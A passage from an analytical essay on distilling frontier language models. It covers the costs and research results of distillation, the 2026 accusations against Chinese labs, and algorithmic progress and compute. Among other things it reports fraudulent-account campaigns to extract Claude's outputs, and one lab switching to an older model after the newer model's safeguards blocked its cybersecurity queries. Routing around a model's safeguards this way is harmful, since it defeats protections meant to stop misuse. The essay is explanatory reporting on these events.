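Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the text so far is "The river was". The teacher gives "wide" 50%, "deep" 30% and "cold" 20%, while the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The loss is about 0.27, and training reduces it by raising the student's probability for "wide" and lowering its probability for "cold".

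A company that pays to use Claude or GPT normally gets only the text. The student then learns to predict that text like any other, and its loss at each position is −ln q(w), where w is the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "wide", the loss is 1.61, and the student learns nothing from this example about how good a choice "deep" would have been. Over many samples, the teacher would write "deep" 30% of the time, so in principle the student can learn the same probabilities from text alone, but it needs many more examples. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes the same distinction and suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for what most labs now do.

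The teacher can also score several of the student's answers to a question against a list of criteria. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, which are missing from the training data if it trains only on the teacher's answers.

With full access, a lab can combine grading with the first method. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had already trained on a teacher's answers and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, the high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours, while learning from the teacher's probabilities raised it to 74.4%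 and took 1,800 chip-hours. Alibaba had full access because it owned the teacher. An outsider could do the same with an open-weight model but not with Claude or GPT.

### What a million answers cost

Suppose an entrant wants a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, long enough to include the teacher's reasoning as well as its conclusion. That is 10 billion tokens, about the size of OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning examples that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists among the defining datasets of its time. At $10 per million tokens, the answers cost $100,000. The table gives the cost at the prices that Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) listed in July.

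| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50.00 | $500,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $150,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $8,700 |

Training the student on these answers costs even less. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 3 × 10^21 operations for one pass through the data. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed would take about 2,500 hours, which costs less than $8,000 at $3 an hour. Several passes would still cost less than getting the answers from most of the teachers in the table.

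The cost of a leader's answers doesn't include the cost of getting the questions. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that good questions are now often harder to get than good answers, especially when each question needs a simulated workplace where the student model can practice on it later. Leading labs pay $5,000 or more for a coding task of this kind, so the $100,000 that would buy a million answers would buy at most 20 tasks.

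Grading is much more expensive. Lambert recalls that the startup Thinking Machines needed roughly 20 to 40 million attempts for the final reinforcement learning run of its first model. If Claude Fable graded 30 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the reading alone would cost $30 million at $10 per million input tokens. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, so it could probably have paid this, though Lambert considers it unaffordable. His other objections seem stronger. A top model is slow, which could leave expensive training chips idle, and a small grader built for the job may do it just as well.

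### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early experiments were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models were hardly better than before this training. The raters had scored them highly because they had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style.

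One part of the study, however, showed that distillation could transfer a narrow skill even in 2023. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the base model with 13 billion parameters scored 20%. Broad imitation of ChatGPT lowered this to 15%, while training on a few thousand ChatGPT-written examples in the style of the test raised it to 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%. The researchers concluded that anyone who wanted a better general model should start from a better base model. One of them, Pieter Abbeel, is now responsible for building such a base model at Amazon.

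Reasoning models give a student model more to learn from because they write out their steps. Training on full solutions can teach the student how to divide up a problem and check the result, which bare answers don't show. DeepSeek tested this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. It put one copy through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and simply trained another on 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its large reasoning model.

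| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy won easily and needed far less computation, not counting what was used to build R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is an efficient way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the current limits probably takes stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Two months later Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and reported 79.5% on AIME 2024. The distilled copy therefore won because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run was too small or not good enough, not because a model of this size can't learn that way.

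*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) needed only 1,000 examples. The researchers chose difficult, varied and well-written ones from a set of 59,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $20 of chip time. The student, also built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME problems to 15. It solved 17 when the software made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, and its teacher, Gemini, solved 18.

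The choice of examples made a large difference. A random 1,000 from the same collection produced a student that solved 11 problems, while all 59,000 produced one that solved 16. A set of 1,000 examples can't have taught the student much mathematics. More likely, Qwen had learned the mathematics in its earlier training, and the examples taught it to reason at length. On graduate-level science questions, which require knowledge as well as long reasoning, s1 scored 59.6%, well below the 73.3% of OpenAI's o1-preview.

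In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple studied when distillation beats ordinary training. They trained students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with full access to the teachers' probabilities. Distillation gave a better result for the same compute if the teacher already existed or would teach many students. If a lab had to train a teacher for a single student, it did better to train the student directly. Ordinary training also did at least as well as distillation once the student had enough data and compute.

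This helps an imitator, because someone else has already paid to train the teacher model. But it suggests that distillation helps most when the student model is small or its developer has little compute, and helps less as the developer approaches the scale of a frontier lab. Apple's models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the exact crossing points may not apply to a model like Kimi K3.

The same study found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between them is too wide. Researchers working on open models still faced a similar problem in 2026. Lambert says that the best public set of reasoning examples still relied on QwQ-32B, by then an old model, and that many teams had failed to make a better one with stronger teachers. This may be because the students' earlier training resembles Qwen's, so Qwen's way of reasoning fits them best. Lambert isn't sure that even the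 full reasoning of Claude or Gemini would make his institute's OLMo models smarter.

By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation significantly improved student models' reasoning, coding and tool use in the company's own experiments, which used fewer examples than the accused labs had collected. Anthropic published no scores or designs for these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, it can train students on the complete reasoning of its best models, which no academic group can do. Both accounts could be true if the gain depends mainly on how well a lab adapts the teacher's answers to its own model, which itself takes research.

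### Accusations and replies

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic also named Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It says the labs mostly used networks of fraudulent accounts, and that some also bought other users' recorded conversations.

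| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day in the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
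| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |

According to Anthropic, the labs copied Claude's answers and also used it for other parts of model development: DeepSeek had it grade answers for reinforcement learning, Zhipu used it to write tasks and filter training data, and Alibaba used it to help build its training software. Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's, so some users who admired Kimi may have been judging it by Claude's replies.

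OpenAI has made similar claims since early 2025, when it accused DeepSeek of using its models' outputs. In February 2026, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access limits, and Google reported attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation just after the company announced Kimi K3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

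Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that by September 30 OpenAI was blaming Moonshot for wide-scale distillation. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence that people linked to Moonshot were responsible.

The accused companies have said little about the details. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025. It said the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have learned from them indirectly. Alibaba did not answer questions from the state-owned Global Times in June 2026. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, a company Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called Anthropic's accusation an attempt to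 "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

China's government gave a fuller reply on July 27, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the American claims lacked any evidence and applied a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is a fair objection to the idea that a lab copied a rival's model released a few weeks earlier, but a lab can also train on models released six months earlier.

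Thinking Machines, an American company, used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune. But Moonshot had published that model for others to download and use, while Anthropic's terms forbid what the company says the Chinese labs did.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own account records. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it presented the February findings as an argument for keeping those limits. But several American companies and government agencies have reported much the same behavior, and none of the replies gives another explanation for the traffic. It is therefore reasonable to believe that large-scale distillation took place. How much it helped is much less certain, because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*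 (2026) points out, the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's progress.

### How much of the progress it explains

Lambert estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of text, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, his institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model.

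In his interview with Shao, Lambert said that Anthropic's evidence did not show theft on a massive scale. The September figures weaken that argument. They add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, and DeepSeek's count rose eightyfold. Better detection could account for some of the increase, and many of the exchanges were grading, cleaning or customer requests rather than finished training examples. But the labs evidently valued access to Claude enough to go to great trouble to get it.

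Lambert's argument from the training process has held up better. Copying helps most at the start of post-training, when the student first learns to reason or to use tools in an unfamiliar field. The student then goes through reinforcement learning, where it has to generate its own attempts. Another model's text can't replace these attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. Labs have put more of their effort into this stage, so copying probably accounts for a smaller share of the final result than it used to. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that a leader's outputs are an efficient way to get reasoning started, but calls the overall effect "oversold" and expects that Chinese labs would lose little if they were cut off.

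The table of exchanges gives some support to this view. The four biggest users in the September count rank in almost the reverse order on quality as on daily volume. In Artificial Analysis's September ranking, Moonshot and Zhipu were ahead of Alibaba and DeepSeek, which used Claude more heavily. Four companies are too few to prove anything, and answers collected in July may improve only later models. But if copying were the main cause of success, Alibaba should have been well ahead of Moonshot.

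A distillation campaign is also unlikely to have contributed much to a model released soon after the campaign began. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity the company saw to the first week of July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Two weeks is hardly enough time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert likewise thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late for K3 or GLM-5.2 to have been trained on its outputs. The July campaign could have contributed to the later Kimi K3.1 Pro, but nobody has shown that it did.

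Distillation probably saved the Chinese labs some months in areas like agents and tool use, where Claude was unusually good, and much less time in mathematics, where they had plenty of other teacher models. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 got within about four months of the leaders on one coding test without an outside teacher model, which suggests that distillation saves only limited time.

### What the leaders can do about it

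Hiding the teacher model's reasoning is the most direct defense, since a student model learns much less from final answers alone. According to Interconnects, Google showed users Gemini's reasoning at first but quickly stopped, probably for this reason. Experiments like *s1* had depended on access to that reasoning. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version. Anthropic and OpenAI both say some of their models' hidden reasoning got out anyway. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from seeing how a model reached its answer.

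Terms of use have been less effective. For years the leading labs have forbidden customers to use their outputs to build competing models, but Lambert knows of no action against any of the smaller developers who ignored this. A contract is also hard to enforce against a company that signed up under someone else's name. Lambert has little sympathy for Anthropic when a competitor simply pays for answers and trains on them. He objects more to attempts to extract what the provider has deliberately hidden. He wants lawmakers to treat the two differently, because academics and small companies depend on ordinary distillation.

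Keeping a model off the market works better. Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which only selected customers can use. When it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab that delays a release by three months therefore delays its imitators by as long, but it also gives up three months of sales. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling access to developers.

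Restricting some models may do little to stop imitators if they can switch to less restricted ones, including those of other labs. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of that model's safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model.

Governments have mostly issued warnings so far. On September 8 the National Security Agency and other US agencies published an advisory about six Chinese companies. American officials have also threatened sanctions, and China has promised countermeasures if they follow through. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers direct extraction fairly easy to stop but the trade in recorded conversations much harder. Lambert expects limits on chips to have far more effect than limits on text,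 because text is easier to move.

Even completely cutting off access to a leader's outputs might not change the ranking of labs for long. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have their own data. If this is right, Moonshot and Zhipu, the two Chinese labs closest to the frontier, would suffer most of the damage.

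### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model can outperform its teacher if it trains only on the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 40% of its attempts. If a lab asks it the same problem eight times, there is a 98% chance that at least one answer will be right. Where the lab can check the answers, it can discard the wrong ones and train the student on correct solutions to problems that the teacher usually gets wrong.

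A stronger base model can also learn more from the same outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. With some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tests. The weaker model's answers had shown GPT-4 what the task was, but much of GPT-4's performance came from abilities it already had.

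A commercial model has apparently outperformed its teacher as well. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Anthropic had full access to the teacher and could choose when to release each model, but a competitor has neither advantage. New Claude and GPT models now appear about every six weeks, so by the time a competitor has collected answers from a new model and trained on them, the leader may well be about to release the next one.

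To overtake the leader, an entrant also has to make advances that no other lab has made yet. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that OpenAI and Google developed the modern transformer-based language model, the laws that relate a model's size to its performance, and reasoning models. Distillation could not have produced the first reasoning model, because there was none to learn from.

An entrant that copies a leader's outputs also has a lot of more routine work to do. It still needs a strong base model, hard tasks with reliable grading, and software that can run tens of millions of attempts without wasting its chips. Lambert says the first set of copied answers only begins a long process of generating more data, filtering it and training again. His podcast partner Florian Brand argues that distillation can't be enough, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open to everyone and any company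 could otherwise catch up with them easily.

Thinking Machines came close to testing whether a well-funded late entrant can catch up this way. It had money, experienced researchers and an open teacher model, Kimi K2.5. It released Inkling, a model with about a trillion parameters, the day before Moonshot announced K3. Lambert described Inkling's scores as decent but short of the frontier.

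## Published research and the falling cost of matching older models

An entrant can train on a leader's answers through distillation and get more efficient methods from published research. How much this helps depends on why the leaders are ahead. An entrant can read about a method, rediscover it or hire someone who knows it. But if the leaders are ahead mainly because they train on a larger scale, the entrant also needs the chips to train at that scale.

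Suppose the compute needed for a fixed level of capability halves every h months. If a training run costs C dollars today, matching it t months from now will cost

C × 2^(−t/h)

The best-known estimate of h comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving time of about eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion run costs about $354 million after one year and $125 million after two. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the two-year cost could be from $25 million to about $310 million.

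Chips also get cheaper, which the formula leaves out. AI chips' computing power per dollar has doubled about every two years, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). At that rate, the $125 million would be closer to $63 million. But C is the price of the final run alone and, like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, excludes the experiments that come before it.

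### How fast methods improve

Most later estimates are faster. Ho reviewed them in 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, but he said this number could easily change.

Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, addressed a question closer to an entrant's: how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score falls after some lab has first reached it. For each score, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute used to reach it, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed typically fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and almost 60-fold by another.

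| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range given | Cost of matching a $1 billion run after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× | About $350 million |
| Follow-up by Ho and others, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | $170 million |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× | $100 million |
| Scher, catching up only | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | $17 million to $63 million |

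The ranges are so wide because researchers have few models with both a known training budget and a comparable score. In Scher's data, the compute needed to reach one score fell only twofold a year, while for another it fell 30,000-fold. A critic suspected that the average depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed both models, the lower average stayed at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable but forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the next year at one score, which is close to Scher's figure.

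Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because the entrant knows the goal is reachable and can train on the outputs of models that have already reached it. The measured fall in cost partly overstates the real one, because newer models have been trained more on material like the benchmarks, and the compute counted for a student model usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

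*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of 3.2-fold a year, nearly the same as the 2024 estimate for training, but it is based on the falling price of using open-weight models. A model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, so this figure does not confirm the training estimate.

### Why the leader stays ahead

The falling cost of matching older models doesn't by itself bring an entrant closer to the frontier, because the leader can use the same improvements. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach an old level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, can reach a higher level on the same budget.

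GPT-3 is an example of both. Training it in 2020 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the startup Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, slightly less than the eighth that the formula predicts from improved methods alone. By 2023, however, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million, so matching GPT-3 was no longer enough to reach the frontier.

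Leaders also keep increasing their compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If methods also improve threefold a year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, while that of an entrant that repeats the same size of run grows only threefold. If the two start level, the leader has five times as much effective compute after one year and 25 times as much after two.

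If capability depends only on effective compute, the same arithmetic gives a lag in months. An entrant that always has a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about ten months. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, it would trail by about seven. Faster shared progress in methods therefore shortens the lag, even if the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in compute. But if the entrant's compute stopped growing while methods improved threefold a year, its lag would grow from ten months to about two years within two years.

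In some markets, a bigger budget buys almost no useful improvement. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and smaller developers can catch up with leaders who have reached one. In direct contests such as financial trading and lawsuits, however, a slightly better model may win most of the reward. A late entrant therefore has better prospects in summarizing office documents than in trading or lawsuits.

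### Scale or secret technique

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from technique. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Most were open-weight models. The researchers estimated each model's training compute from its parameters and training tokens, by the usual rule of thumb, then fitted this equation:

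ln[score / (1 − score)] = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of the score, after a correction for guessing. Log-odds account for the greater difficulty of going from 90% to 95% than from 50% to 55%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures the improvement that all developers shared between one period and the next. The company term captures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better than their compute would predict. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

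Dividing each term by 0.79 converts it into an equivalent increase in compute, expressed as a power of ten. The last period's term is 0.69, which gives about 0.88, so shared progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^0.88, or 7.5. The periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score. Company technique explains 14% to 18%, shared progress explains less than that, and 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Much of what looks like secret knowledge is evidently either something companies can't reliably repeat or a result of building models for different purposes.

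The company figures also need care. Microsoft comes out about 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek only 2.3 times, which doesn't match their relative standing at the frontier. Microsoft was then known for its small Phi models, which it trained largely on text written by bigger models, and the compute figure excludes those bigger models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as secret sauce, so part of what they measure is distillation. In the same regression, OpenAI is about ten times and Anthropic about nine times as efficient as small developers. But both margins of error include no advantage, so the study is weak evidence of how much secret technique the two main specialist labs have.

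### How much of the frontier is compute

The study's most quoted result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30% and GPT-4.5 scored 85%, with about 5,000 times as much compute by the study's figures.

This result depends heavily on how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which it has not published. The study uses a website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. A reader commenting on Scher's post estimated about 2 × 10^26, a twentieth as much. The first column of the table shows the published contributions to the gain in log-odds. The second shows them recalculated with the lower estimate. The third shows them with the study's original estimate but its separate regression for the 61 larger models from major developers,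 in which ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds.

| Source of the gain | As published | Lower compute for GPT-4.5 | Larger models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Shared progress | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Company technique | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Total, after rounding | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Compute is the largest contributor in every column, but technique contributes more in the recalculated ones. In the last column, shared progress and company technique together contribute almost as much as compute. Mertens and colleagues read the negative figure for the individual model as a sign that GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards, but an overestimate of its compute would also produce a negative figure. When they repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, compute still dominated. However, this excluded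 the large closed models that an entrant would most want to know about.

Technique mattered far more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years, and shared progress and company technique contributed about equally. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with the least compute. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the original's outputs. The compute figure is too small to include the larger model's training, so a company starting from nothing could not have made Minitron with so little compute.

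A regression of this kind also attributes to compute some gains that depend on researchers' knowledge. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, point out that much research on model design makes larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or chips from running out of memory, rather than making a run of a given size cheaper. A lab that solves such a problem trains a bigger model, and the regression attributes the whole gain to scale. An entrant with the same chips but without the solution wouldn't get that gain. Llama 4 was a poor model even though Meta had the chips for it.

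The company term has a similar limitation. It holds a developer's advantage constant over the whole period, so the effect of a secret that OpenAI discovered in 2024 and its rivals learned in 2025 would mostly be attributed to other factors.

The study is also limited by its benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice test. The regression would count any points gained by training for the test as technique. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can finish a long programming task. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because their data don't cover the compute these models use during reasoning. When they added ten such models, frontier progress depended less on scale. On a mathematics benchmark, which rewards specialized training more, shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

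The study is therefore good evidence that no one could lead in early 2025 without a great deal of compute, but much weaker evidence about post-training, which it barely measures. Labs competed on post-training in 2026, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have all found it harder to buy than chips.

### Whether smaller entrants gain as much

The formula at the start of this section assumes that a better method saves everyone the same fraction of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the largest savings depend on scale.

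Researchers trained small language models with and without the main improvements of recent years. Most changes saved less than half the compute, whatever the size of the run. The exception was the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, grew with compute. The transformer was about eight times as efficient in the smallest runs and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. Extrapolating the trend to about 10^22 operations, the scale of a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage.

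The other change that depended on scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more text, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed at that scale by a further factor of 3.7. Together, all the changes they examined have made a run of that size about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. For a run of 10^16 operations, the gain may be only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

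The researchers conclude that better methods have helped large developers more than small ones. That is certainly true of academics, but less clearly true of the companies in this comparison. An H100 can do 10^16 operations in about half a minute. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 to train, far above the scale at which the transformer's advantage is already very large. Nobody has publicly tested whether newer methods work better at 10^26 operations than at 10^24, which is the open question for a well-funded entrant. Even the published result relies on a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs stopped about five orders of magnitude below the scale in question.

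Methods that favor large runs may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found them because they were working with ever more compute. A lab short of chips has a reason to look for methods that don't favor large runs, as DeepSeek did with its published designs.

The size of a lab's experiments also affects which methods it discovers. Some methods show a clear benefit only in large experiments, and others only in small ones. A lab that can afford only small experiments will therefore discard some good ideas and spend money on bad ones. Published results help an entrant most in these cases, because someone else has already paid for the large experiment.

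### How methods reach an entrant

Published research is the cheapest way for late entrants to acquire new techniques. Muon, the optimizer that Microsoft adapted for MAI-Base-2, came out of a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible on eight chips. Moonshot had already used it for Kimi K2, and Zhipu for GLM-4.5. None of the three companies had to hire anyone or break an agreement to get it.

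Patel and Han measured roughly how much an entrant could gain from public material alone. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. The newest data matched the performance of the oldest with a twelfth of the compute, and the newest recipe reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That is much slower than the 2024 estimate of threefold a year, but secret methods don't necessarily explain the difference. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, too few to benefit from methods that need scale, and the results would probably differ on a test of harder skills such as coding.

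The experiment also suggests that an entrant should pay more attention to data than to model design. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same copy of the web, so the gain came from choosing better text. An entrant can download these datasets and improve on them, but not the tasks that experts write for the leading labs, which spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI.

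Open weights reveal design details that a paper may omit, such as the size of each layer, but not the training text or the developer's failed experiments.

Researchers take that kind of knowledge with them when they change labs, which is one reason Meta and xAI paid so much to hire them. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees changing companies, because the leaders had largely stopped publishing. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave almost no such information. This observation covers only a few companies and is not based on a count of papers. Outsiders can see staff moves, but not what knowledge employees take with them.

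The leading labs remained secretive in 2026. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November, Pachocki wrote that the decision took some consideration because the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. Both companies published the curves to help labs agree on safety limits. Rivals can use them to judge how far behind they are, as Microsoft did, but not to learn how to train a better model.

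Secrecy tends to delay entrants rather than stop them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that unpublished methods could greatly slow developers with small budgets, but that these developers still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. The length of the delay depends on how fast public methods improve. A secret that cuts the compute needed to a third gives a year's lead if public methods improve threefold a year, and less than six months if they improve tenfold.

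All these studies use models from before the 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining that Cotra and Denain measured. If unpublished methods caused much of that acceleration, they now account for more of the leaders' advantage than these studies suggest.

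## Prospects for the next contenders

OpenAI and Anthropic both do research using models that outsiders cannot buy. If those models speed up the search for better training methods, and better methods produce stronger models, a lead could grow by itself, making it harder each year for late entrants to catch up. Both companies published figures relevant to this argument in late 2026.

### The models that leaders keep for themselves

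On December 4, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published results for three unreleased Claude models. Anthropic rates its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| 2026 | Released model | Unreleased model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 |
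| November | 179.4 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 |

Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points between June and November. At that pace, an entrant that matched Fable 5.2 in November would still have been about three and a half months behind the model Anthropic's own researchers were using. At the slower rate that Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier, the entrant would have been about six months behind.

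The difference also grew in each row, as the argument predicts, but there are only three rows, and Anthropic chose which models to show. The scores also don't measure how much the unreleased models help with research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

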